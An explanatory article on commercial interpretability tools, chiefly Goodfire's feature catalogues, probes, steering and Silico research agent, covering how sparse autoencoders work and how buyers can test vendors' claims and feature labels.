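# Commercial claims about interpretability products and the evidence behind them

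## How these tools read, label and adjust a model

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Engineers set up a language model as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, and training on large amounts of text sets their values, so nobody writes the rules the model follows. Anyone who has the finished model can look up every number, but the numbers come without an explanation, which interpretability researchers try to supply.

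Some companies now sell tools built on this research. Goodfire, a public benefit corporation, has the fullest public record. In September 2024 it released a preview that let users inspect and adjust Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. It later offered a larger Llama model through an API (a service that a customer's own software can call), and by February 2026 it had marked both the demo and the API as deprecated. On the page for its current product, Silico, titled *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire invites customers to "Decompose your model into interpretable features". "Feature" is a technical term here, with a narrower meaning than in everyday use.

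### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to the list. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The numbers for a given token at a given point in the network are the model's activations there. A list of n numbers is also a vector, an arrow in n-dimensional space, so researchers can describe directions in the space of activations.

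A neuron, a single unit that outputs one number, is easier to interpret if it stands for one thing. Some neurons in image models do, such as one that responds to curves and another that responds to dog snouts. This seems to be rare in large language models, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a simple picture of how that can work. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread, so neuron 1 alone would mean nothing in particular.

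Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for the general phenomenon, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction instead of its own neuron. Only n directions can be exactly at right angles to one another in n dimensions, but a high-dimensional space has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. Because the angles are not exact, the concepts interfere, and one active concept looks like a faint activation of others. This interference is a minor problem when most concepts are absent most of the time. In the group's smallest experiment, a network had to represent five artificial concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were often present, it stored two and dropped three. As they became rarer, it began to store the extra ones too, with some interference. The experiments used tiny networks and made-up data, and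 the researchers wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts lie along directions, somebody has to find the directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on activations recorded from the model, while the model itself stays fixed. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of feature values, one value fᵢ for each feature i:

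fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights, as long as h. The dot means: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products. The offset bᵢ shifts the result, and ReLU replaces anything below zero with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the features that are on:

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

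Each dᵢ is a direction in activation space, c is a constant vector, and m is the number of features, usually far larger than n. The directions dᵢ together are the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights so as to make this loss small, on average, over a great many activations:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₘ‖dₘ‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. Ideally, the penalty would depend on the number of active features, but a count changes in jumps and gives training no slope to follow. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains that the sum is used as a substitute. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms, so a higher λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction.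 The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise training could lower it by shrinking every fᵢ and stretching every dᵢ, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's production models. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% was lost. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they never came on in a sample of ten million tokens, so only some 12 million of the 34 million were active in that sample. The group thought it had probably missed most of the model's features, which might outnumber those it found by orders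 of magnitude.

SAEs also learn duplicate features. The penalty is the same for two copies of a feature at half strength as for one at full strength. Goodfire's engineers reported often finding such "echo" features in their own SAE.

### From a feature to a catalogue entry

The loss does not refer to meaning, so training produces numbered directions that are named afterwards. Labelling a feature means collecting passages of text on which it is active, usually those where it is strongest, asking a language model what they have in common, and publishing the answer as the label. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the technical account of the 2024 preview, describes a variant that samples passages from the whole range of activation strengths and uses Claude to write the labels. Sampling the whole range matters because the passages that activate a feature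 most strongly can have much more in common than those that activate it weakly. At its strongest, the feature that Templeton and colleagues labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" responded almost only to the bridge, and more weakly it responded to other bridges and tourist sights.

A feature catalogue is a large, searchable collection of these pairs. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* presented one as an interactive map, and customers could use its entries through the API.

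A label written this way summarises the inputs that switch a feature on. Finding out what the feature does to the model's output requires intervening on it. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists these as two different ways to interpret a feature, and they can give different answers. Goodfire admitted that its labelling worked poorly for many of the most influential features, which often activate on punctuation or formatting tokens. Claude tended to label these features as being about the token itself and missed the information they carried about the surrounding text. Buyers can test whether a given label is accurate, and researchers have done so with mixed results.

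### Reading: thresholds and probes

The simplest way to use a feature is to watch its value. Take a toy model with only three numbers in its activations, and a feature with weights e = (0.8, 0, 0.6) and offset b = −1. One token produces h = (2, 1, 3). The feature's value is 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 2.4. A second token produces h = (1, 4, 0.5), which gives 0.8 + 0 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.1. A tool with its alarm threshold at 2 flags the first token and passes the second. (The middle neuron is four times as active on the second token, but its weight is zero and it makes no difference.)

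If no ready-made feature matches what a customer needs to detect, the usual solution is a probe, a small classifier trained for that task. To detect phone numbers, for example, the builder gathers texts with and without them, records the model's activations h on each, and fits weights w and an offset b so that w · h + b is high for the first group and low for the second. Probes of this kind are older than SAEs and don't need an SAE's dictionary of features or the labels attached to them, because each probe is a single direction trained for one purpose.

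Another option is to train the probe on feature values. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran every recorded activation through an SAE's encoder, which gave between about 16,000 and a million feature values per text. They kept the k features whose average values differed most between the positive and negative examples, then fitted an ordinary classifier to those features. They used k = 16 for a probe that a person can read and k = 128 for better performance.

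A probe trained on SAE features is easier to inspect because its inputs have labels. For a probe meant to recognise the phrase "living room", Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight chosen features by relevance. One labelled as mentions of living rooms came first, and one about materials for scientific experiments came last, making it an obvious candidate for removal. A probe trained on raw activations has no such list to inspect. However, an SAE probe can't use any information the SAE fails to capture. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* gives this as the reason to expect SAE probes to do worse when training data are plentiful. Published comparisons differ on which kind of probe detects better.

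Products sold under the word "interpretability" use both dictionary features and probes. When the Japanese company Rakuten wanted to detect personal data in messages to its AI agents, Goodfire tried "a portfolio of different methods" on its own platform, then called Ember, and chose SAE probes. Goodfire's home page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, lists work with dictionary features next to work with probes. So a detector described as interpretability-based may contain no dictionary, in which case the vendor's feature catalogue, however impressive, is irrelevant to how the detector works.

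### Writing: steering

The same directions allow changes to a model while it runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations at some layer and lets the remaining layers carry on from there:

h′ = h + αd

The vector d is the direction, and α is the strength, which is positive to amplify the feature and negative to suppress it. The second token from the toy example has h = (1, 4, 0.5). With d = (0.8, 0, 0.6) and α = 5, h′ = (5, 4, 3.5), and the feature's value rises from 0.1 to 5.1. With α = −1.1, h′ = (0.12, 4, −0.16), and the feature is off. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used the same numbers for reading and writing, as this example does. Most later SAEs learn eᵢ and dᵢ separately.

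Templeton and colleagues used a variant called clamping. They split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, set one feature to a fixed value v, rebuilt the activation and added the error back unchanged. This gives h′ = h + (v − fᵢ)dᵢ, which is the steering formula with a strength that varies from token to token. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Goodfire's 2024 preview also kept the error term, so its edits didn't change whatever the SAE had failed to capture.

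The strength of an adjustment is hard to get right. Templeton and colleagues found that they typically had to push a feature beyond its natural range to get an interesting effect, and that at around a hundred times its maximum the model produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Goodfire capped feature strength in its preview at the highest value seen in its labelling data, and reported that some features steered the model reliably while others that looked very similar did little or nothing. The company conjectured that a model may spread one concept over several layers, so that an edit at a single layer changes only part of it. Turning a behaviour down was often harder than turning it up, because any copies of a feature had to be suppressed too.

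An SAE is optional here too, because d can also be the average activation on examples of a concept minus the average on counterexamples. Determining which source of directions gives better control, and whether either beats a well-written prompt, requires experiments.

Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, argued in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that it is too naive to assume each concept has a single direction. He gave the example of the days of the week, which a model can represent as points on a circle. A straight push from Monday towards Friday leaves the circle and cuts across its middle. Goodfire's more recent work steers along the curve instead. If he is right, a catalogue of single directions leaves out part of the model's structure, even when every label is correct.

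### Measuring the dictionary and measuring its use

Vendors and researchers report several measures of an SAE's quality, including reconstruction error and L0, the average number of active features per token. Another measure, which Goodfire calls fidelity, is how much worse the model predicts text when it uses the rebuilt activations, as a share of the damage from setting the SAE's output to zero. By the company's formula, a perfect SAE scores 0. Some measures assess readability, for instance how well a language model can use a feature's label to tell passages that activate the feature from passages that do not. These measures all describe the dictionary, while a downstream evaluation tests whether the dictionary helps with a practical task, such as catching personal data or changing a behaviour without side effects.

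There is a good excuse for using dictionary measures in place of practical ones. As Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers rely on proxies. Templeton and colleagues said their own training loss was a proxy too. Some of the proxies are bad. Chanin audited SAEBench, the most widely used suite of tests for SAEs, and found that at one setting two of its scores fell as training went on, so an untrained dictionary would have scored higher than a trained one. In an early copy of Goodfire's 2024 post, *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, the company's chief scientist, McGrath (2024), wrote that the common belief that a lower L0 means more interpretable features had not proved particularly accurate in the team's experience, and that the true evaluation of the technology lies in what it enables. The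 version with the 2026 deprecation notice still states the common belief but omits both remarks.

An SAE can score well on reconstruction even when the model it was trained on has learned nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) compares SAEs trained on two image models with SAEs trained on a version with random weights. Their reconstruction scores overlapped, with the share of variance explained ranging from 0.65 to 0.94 for the trained models and from 0.59 to 0.92 for the random baseline. The scores differed more on recognising anatomical classes, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best sparse codes from the trained models reached about 0.82 and 0.85, compared with 0.61 to 0.65 for the random baseline. The models' original activations, without any SAE, scored 0.91.

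That last number is the baseline, and a downstream result means little without one. To test their own SAEs, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted an objectively measurable task that people outside the field cared about, and well-implemented rival methods to compare against. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes improve a practitioner's existing toolkit. They first used validation data to pick the best of a set of ordinary methods and recorded its score on fresh test data. Then they added SAE probes to the set and repeated the procedure. The difference between the two test scores is what the SAE contributed, and it can be zero or negative even if the dictionary looks good.

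## What the companies promise, and how to turn a promise into a test

### From a feature catalogue to a research agent

Goodfire has announced three funding rounds totaling $207 million. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the first, in August 2024. In *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, Deng (2024) wrote that the start-up was developing tools to debug AI systems by looking at their internal workings.

Ember followed in December 2024 as an API for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire described features as its core interface. Customers could browse and search the catalogue by hand, or they could use Auto Steer. According to Contrary Research's profile of the company, the customer types a short prompt, and Auto Steer finds relevant features, sets a strength for each and returns edits ready to apply. Goodfire listed Rakuten among the early users, as well as Apollo Research and Haize Labs, which test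 AI systems for safety.

According to Goodfire's *Our Approach to Safety*, the company removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour from the catalogue before releasing it to customers, and safety researchers had to ask for access to them. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that a customer who found no entry for a dangerous concept couldn't conclude that the model lacked it.

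Menlo Ventures led Goodfire's $50 million Series A in April 2025, and Anthropic also invested. That month Goodfire added a note to the Ember launch post saying that Ember had grown into a general-purpose platform for many kinds of model. B Capital led the $150 million Series B in February 2026, which valued the company at $1.25 billion. Goodfire's announcement of that round, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, presents a "model design environment" that the company uses for its own research and also brings to customers, both to design models (which includes training them and monitoring them in use) and to make scientific discoveries. The announcement doesn't offer a public catalogue. Goodfire was looking for "a few select design partners".

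Goodfire has since deprecated Ember's public API, although an October 2025 copy of its *Quickstart* documentation still includes instructions for getting a key. In January 2025, Goodfire separately announced open-source versions of its SAEs for both Llama models, so outsiders can test claims about the SAEs without the API.

Goodfire released Silico, its current product, in the spring of 2026. On its sales page, Goodfire describes a workspace for training and debugging models, with an agent, the "model neuroscientist", that plans and runs experiments. At first, customers had to request access. By August 2026 Goodfire was selling subscriptions at $1,000 a month, as Dan Balsam explained on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The fee buys credits for roughly five to ten autonomous experiments a week, or about $23 to $46 each for a customer who uses them all. Customers can also spend credits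 on computing time, or connect their own machines at no extra charge. Verdantix, a research firm, lists a downloadable version for macOS, an enterprise version that runs on a customer's own infrastructure, and consulting. Goodfire still sells bespoke projects staffed by its own researchers, which the podcast's host said can easily cost seven figures.

The change from catalogue to agent affects what a buyer can check. A catalogue is a fixed list, so two people can test the same feature's label. A research agent produces a new analysis for each project, so a good result on one project is weak evidence about the next. Goodfire had already written in *You and Your Research Agent* (October 2025) that agents still fell short in some parts of interpretability research. Balsam said that even a brilliant coding agent can miss a detail that invalidates its result, and that Goodfire had built loops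 of several agents into Silico to reduce such failures. To find out how well the loops work, someone would have to run Silico on many problems with known answers and count how many it gets right.

### How the wording changes with the audience

The boldest language is in the material for investors. In its seed press release, Goodfire compared its planned controls to "brain surgery" on a model and said they could reduce the need for expensive retraining and trial-and-error prompting. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, which Goodfire published for its next round, says Ember gives customers "direct, programmable access" to a model's "internal thoughts". Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures added that the company would help enterprises "truly understand, guide, and control" their AI systems.

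Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more careful in the same announcement. He called mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering how a network computes its outputs) "among the best bets" for making models understandable and steerable. This is an opinion about where the field may lead, so a buyer who sees Anthropic among the investors shouldn't take it as a test result for Ember.

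Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, also sounds more cautious than the people introducing him. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, the host told listeners that Ho predicts "we'll fully decode neural nets by 2028". In the conversation itself, Ho called current understanding "baseline rudimentary" and said the field was young and had a lot left to figure out. He hoped a future system would answer questions such as "Why did you come up with this response?" with a faithful explanation.

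Goodfire describes much of this to customers in the present tense. On the Silico page, it invites them to run a "health check" on a model and to "diagnose failures before they occur in production". On its home page, it promises to take AI training "from alchemy to precision engineering". The *Quickstart* said that Ember's users could modify features "to precisely control model outputs".

Goodfire's staff have been quite open about the limits in interviews. In Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a February 2026 podcast, Myra Deng, by then head of product, described the company's attempts to detect hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data. The team tried SAE probes first. In many cases, she said, probes trained on raw activations seemed to do better, which was a bit surprising if an SAE has already separated out the relevant concepts. The personal-data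 detector for Rakuten was an exception, which she attributed largely to noisy training data. Her colleague Mark Bissell concluded that a customer who already knows which behaviour to look for is often better off training a probe on it than relying on an SAE to have found a matching feature.

Deng said that steering with the company's first API, apparently Ember, "still fell short of black box techniques like prompting or fine tuning", which work without looking inside the model. Fifteen months earlier, Ho (2024) had announced in *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* that "Neuron programming is the future" and that black-box techniques alone would not give engineers safe and reliable systems. Both statements can be true, because Ho wrote "alone". But a developer choosing between a prompt and a feature edit needed Deng's comparison, and the product's instructions didn't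 include it.

Balsam has since gone further and called steering "cheating" as a solution. He thinks it is excellent proof that someone has found a mechanism that matters, because changing the mechanism changes the output. But he wants training to produce a correct model in the first place, and he said Goodfire had made much more progress in taking models apart than in putting them back together better.

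These admissions help to explain why the company moved on from its catalogue. They also count in Goodfire's favour, since few sellers volunteer that a standard alternative beat their product. But the Silico sales page contains no similar admissions, so a buyer who reads only that page will get a higher opinion of the technology than the company's head of product expressed on a podcast.

Vendors have used SAEs because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire itself, questioned this premise of the catalogue in October 2026, arguing that most neurons have one main meaning and that poor tools had hidden it. At OpenAI in 2023, he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now puts the share with a single main meaning at about 70%, based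 on a random sample of 500. His preliminary estimate for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, is about 90%, though the blogger thezvi warned in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not comparable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does. If Cammarata is right, vendors could label neurons directly, without an SAE and its reconstruction error, but buyers would still have to check whether the labels were true.

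### Guide Labs and the AI laboratories

Guide Labs builds concepts into its model instead of extracting them afterwards. The language model it presented in February 2026 has a concept layer, a stage of the network in which separate units stand for separate concepts. Goodfire's tools leave a customer's model in place, so a buyer can compare them with other tools on the same model. A Guide Labs customer has to adopt a new model, so the natural baseline is an ordinary model of about the same size and training cost. If the concept layer makes the model worse at its job, the customer gives up that performance in exchange for the explanation. The names of the concepts need the same checks as SAE labels, because a unit that training has tied to a concept may also respond to other things.

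The large AI laboratories mostly use such tools on their own models. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic has probes that flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user. Balsam said that Google also uses probe-based guardrails, and that OpenAI may be the exception. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the practice is evidence that probes can be worth running at scale, though much weaker evidence for feature catalogues.

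An outside vendor needs access to a model's activations, which in practice limits it to openly available models such as Llama and Kimi, or models that customers train themselves. A company that only sends text to Claude or Gemini through an API can't attach a probe to either.

### The parts of a testable claim

Goodfire promises to "diagnose failures before they occur in production", but doesn't specify which failures. No result could prove this promise false, because if a customer's model fails anyway, the failure may be of a kind the promise didn't cover. To test such a promise, the buyer and the seller have to agree on a model, a task, a metric, a baseline, a test population and an independent tester.

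The model matters because results on one may not carry over to another. Goodfire advertises that Silico "works across all types of AI models". The software may run on all of them, and the company has shown that size is not an obstacle. During the Latent Space interview, Bissell steered Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, while it was looking for a bug in a large code base. He turned up a feature associated with Gen Z slang, and the model began to write in slang but continued to call its tools correctly. This is impressive engineering, although Bissell called the demo hastily assembled and fragile. But a method that runs on a model may not be useful on it. Booth reports that Goodfire had tested a training technique it unveiled in November 2026 only on models roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems. A co-author expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, but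 that prediction is still untested.

The task should be a decision the customer has to make. "Run a health check" is too vague, but Goodfire's examples of what the check can find, such as undertraining and feature collapse, are more specific. For example, a buyer can give the tool twenty versions of a model, some of which stopped training too early, and test whether it picks those out.

A buyer should ask for a metric's typical value as well as its best one. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps and sometimes continue after they have settled on an answer. Goodfire claims on its home page that a probe can detect that point and stop the model early, "saving up to 68% of tokens with minimal accuracy loss". This is better than most marketing claims because it includes a number, but "up to" marks the most favourable case, and "minimal" could mean a tenth of a percentage point or two points.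 A customer would want the average reduction in tokens on its own questions, along with the loss of accuracy.

Sellers most often leave out the baseline, and Deng's remarks show how much can depend on it. The slang demo had no baseline, although a one-line prompt can also make a model write in slang. For Silico, the obvious baseline is a general coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex. Balsam said that users consistently find Silico's "research taste" far better, and he hoped to find ways to make the difference more quantitative. Because Silico's agents run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a tester could measure what the subscription adds by giving the same underlying model the same computing budget with and without Goodfire's additions, then comparing how many research problems each version solves.

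The test population is the set of cases used to measure the result. It should resemble the cases the customer will meet, which can be hard to arrange. Rakuten couldn't let anyone train a detector on its customers' real personal data, so Goodfire trained on synthetic text and evaluated on real text. A score on synthetic text alone would have left out performance on real text, which was the harder part of the problem.

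Finally, an independent tester is someone who loses nothing if the product fails. Goodfire's partners don't quite meet that standard. Patrick Hsu of the Arc Institute praised the company's tools in the Series A announcement, but his institute was one of its earliest collaborators. Balsam's report that a one-day internal hackathon produced state-of-the-art results in several niche areas comes from the seller. Goodfire does have one independent audit, and its *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* reports that the auditors found no exceptions. SOC 2 is a standard for how a company protects data and runs its systems, so the audit gives customers some reassurance about sharing a confidential model, but the auditors had no reason to check whether a feature's label is right.

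### Ember's sentiment classifier

The Ember launch post contains a small claim that is good to practise on. Goodfire built a financial sentiment classifier, which sorts financial text by whether the news is good or bad. The classifier took the values of three features of Llama 3.1 8B, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion", and fed them into a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is this feature's value above 0.4?" The tree reached 75% accuracy "with minimal tuning". Goodfire added that initial testing suggested possible advantages in speed and cost over fine-tuning and few-shot prompting (giving a model a few worked examples in the prompt), and that such classifiers might generalise better than fine-tuned ones.

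| Part of the claim | In the launch post | Missing from the post |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B with a decision tree on three SAE features | How Goodfire chose the three features |
| Task | Financial sentiment analysis | The categories, and whether "neutral" is one of them |
| Metric | 75% accuracy | The number of test texts and the score for each category |
| Baseline | Prompting and fine-tuning, mentioned without figures | Their accuracy, speed and cost on the same texts |
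| Test population | None | The dataset, and how Goodfire separated training texts from test texts |
| Independent tester | None | A result from outside the company |

Goodfire refers readers to a notebook of runnable code for the implementation. With that and the open-source SAE, an outsider could try to rebuild the classifier and fill several of these gaps. Until they are filled, readers can't tell whether 75% is a good result or a worthless one.

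If there are two categories with half the texts in each, guessing gives 50%, and 75% is a real improvement. But if three quarters of the texts are neutral, a program that labels every text "neutral" also scores 75%. A separate score for each category would distinguish these cases, because that program gets every positive and negative text wrong. Separate scores are especially useful here because none of the three labels describes bad news. The tree presumably has to identify a profit warning by low values on all three features, which a weather report would also have.

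The margin of error depends on the number of test texts. For an accuracy p measured on n texts, the usual 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.75 and n = 100, the margin is 8.5 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 66% to 84%. With 1,000 texts, the margin shrinks to 2.7 points.

How Goodfire picked the features matters even more, because an SAE offers so many to choose from. Suppose 10,000 features unrelated to sentiment each switch on at random for half of all texts. If each is scored on the same 100 texts, with "on" taken to mean good news or bad news, whichever fits better, the best feature will get about 70 texts right by luck. A tree that combines three lucky features can do better still. On new texts, all of them would fall back to 50%. The remedy is to choose the features and thresholds on one set of texts and measure accuracy on a separate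 set. Goodfire may well have done so, and two of its labels sound relevant to the mood of a business report, which is some evidence against pure luck. The third, about ownership stakes, sounds more like a topic than a mood. It may have been useful because of the mix of stories in one dataset, in which case it would stop helping on text from another source.

The test also needs baselines. The most informative is the same Llama model with a plain prompt asking whether the text is good or bad news, since every Ember customer already had that option. A probe on the raw activations would show whether the SAE adds anything, and a simple count of positive and negative words would show whether the task needs a language model. Reading a feature requires running the text through at least the lower layers of Llama 3.1 8B, so the cost comparison depends on whether the customer would run the model on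 that text anyway. If so, the tree adds almost nothing to the bill. Otherwise, the customer would be paying to run an eight-billion-parameter model just to get three feature values, and a small fine-tuned classifier could easily be cheaper.

A complete version of the claim might read: "A decision tree on three features of Llama 3.1 8B, chosen using only the training texts, sorts financial news into good, bad and neutral. On 1,000 articles from publishers absent from the training texts, it is at least as accurate in each category as the same model with a five-example prompt, at a tenth of the cost. Someone with no stake in Goodfire took the measurements." Every number here is invented, but a seller could supply real figures of each kind, and a tester could find any of them to be wrong.

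Goodfire modestly described the original as a first experiment, and it is fair evidence that a classifier can run on a handful of features. It can't support a promise of precise control or better performance than a prompt. The tree might be worth using even if it performs worse than the prompt, because a person can see which of the three values led to an answer. A bank that must justify its decisions might accept lower accuracy in exchange for that explanation. But the explanation is only as good as the feature labels. If the "gradual improvement" feature also activates for gradual decline, the bank will have a clear but wrong account of why the tree answered as it did.

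## Checking whether a feature's label is true

The bank in the last example would be relying on a guess. A language model generated the name "gradual improvement" from some passages that activate the feature, and the name may not describe how the feature behaves on other passages.

### How labels go wrong

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe an open-source pipeline for labelling features in bulk. They recorded a model's activations on ten million tokens of text. For each feature, they showed Llama 3.1 70B forty short passages with the active tokens marked and asked it for a concise description. They estimated that a million labels would cost $200. Testing the labels with one of their cheaper methods would cost about thirty times as much, so a company can easily afford a huge catalogue of labels that it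 has hardly checked.

The choice of passages affects the label. Given only the passages that activated one feature most strongly, the language model labeled the feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When given passages from the whole range of activation strengths, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The first label scored 0.74 and the second 0.93 on a test where guessing scores 0.5. A customer who used this feature to find passages about buffers would also get some about Buffy.

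Sampling the whole range can also produce a worse label. The strongest passages for another feature were clearly about food and leftovers, and the label written from them scored 0.89. With a wider sample, the language model missed this pattern and wrote a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. Wider samples still gave better labels on average. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) similarly reports that labels based on the strongest examples mainly described text in one or a few languages and missed the weaker activations.

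Some features can't be described well by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Google's open model Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. The passages that activate it have no simple theme, and its ordinary label scored only 0.6. A catalogue with one label per feature usually leaves out this effect on the output, which is what matters for steering.

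### How researchers score a label

The oldest method for scoring labels is simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2. A language model receives the label and a passage, and predicts how strongly the feature is active on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually ran it on a few passages and over-represented those that activated the feature most strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* repeated the test using only randomly chosen passages. The scores fell significantly, although SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives.

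Paulo and colleagues used detection, which takes less compute. They gave a language model a feature's label and five passages in random order, and asked which passages activate the feature. For each feature they used 100 inactive passages and 100 active ones, with ten active passages from each tenth of the range of activation strengths. The score is the share of correct answers. Randomly assigned labels scored 0.51, and the median for real labels was about 0.74.

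In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the language model judges whether the label describes the marked tokens. A label can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection. One feature, labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The label correctly describes words like "is", but "is" appears in so many passages that the label is little help in predicting which ones activate the feature. Another label, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and only 0.19 on simulation, because it doesn't specify which part of the address activates the feature. When people rated a sample of labels, their ratings correlated best with fuzzing (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one method.

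These three methods test what activates the feature. To test its effect on the output, the group generated text from the same prompts with and without an intervention on the feature. Another language model then measured how much more probable the label became after reading the altered text:

S = average of [log p(label | altered text) − log p(label | ordinary text)]

Interventions can be compared fairly only if they disturb the model equally, since one strong enough to make the model repeat a single word is very easy to describe. Features from a trained SAE scored higher than features from an untrained one. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so a poor ordinary label doesn't prove that a feature is useless.

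A label can score well and still be too narrow or too broad. Most features are active in less than 0.1% of text, so randomly chosen inactive passages usually have nothing to do with the label. Suppose a feature is labelled "the word 'bank' in discussions of finance" but is active on "bank" everywhere, including in passages about river banks. Few of the inactive passages will contain the word, and only a small share of the active ones will be about river banks, which would expose the mistake. Paulo and colleagues suggest using passages that activate similar features as harder negative examples. They cite McGrath's 2024 post for Goodfire as one of two works showing that a significant fraction of labels can't distinguish a feature from its close neighbours.

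Researchers disagree about how far to trust these scores. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes a new kind of SAE, leaves the automated label score out of its evaluation because "its reliability has been questioned". *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses the score as its main measure of whether a model's neurons are readable. The average score for 100 neurons was 0.866, compared with 0.565 for an ordinary dense model. This gap is good evidence that the two models differ, but much weaker evidence about any particular label. Each neuron's score came from only 20 passages, so its margin of error is roughly 15 percentage points. The active passages were also sampled in proportion to activation strength, which favours easy cases.

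### Precision and recall from counts

In this invented example, a retailer wants to find refund requests among 100,000 customer messages, and the vendor's catalogue has a feature labelled "customer asks for a refund". The retailer's staff have read every message.

| | Refund request | Something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Feature inactive | 400 | 98,800 | 99,200 |
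| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of messages that activate the feature that also fit the label (600 ÷ 800 = 75%). Recall is the share of messages fitting the label that activate the feature (600 ÷ 1,000 = 60%). Some papers measure how well the label predicts the feature instead of how well the feature finds the concept. This swaps the two numbers, so a buyer should ask which way a vendor calculated them.

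Suppose that 78 of the 80 messages that activate a feature most strongly are refund requests. A language model that sees only those 80 could reasonably label the feature "refund requests", because the label fits 97.5% of them. But it fits 522 of the other 720 messages that activate the feature, or 72.5%.

A detection test of the label might use 100 active and 100 inactive messages and a judge who never misreads one. About 75 of the active messages are refund requests, and the judge gets those right. Only 0.4% of the inactive messages are refund requests, so the judge gets nearly all of the inactive messages right too. The score is about 0.87, which looks excellent even though the feature misses 40% of refund requests. If there had been 6,000 refund requests and the feature had still been active on only 600, its recall would be 10%, but the detection score would fall only to about 0.85.

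Refund requests are rare among the messages that don't activate the feature, so a random sample of those messages contains very few missed cases. To measure recall, the retailer has to start with known refund requests. It can take messages from customers who later received refunds, confirm that each one asks for a refund, and count how many activate the feature.

### Splitting and absorption

Recall can be poor because the SAE has divided one concept among several features, rather than because the labeller made a mistake. Researchers call this feature splitting when a larger dictionary has several narrow features in place of a broad one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example from Bricken and colleagues. A small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while a larger SAE had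 three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

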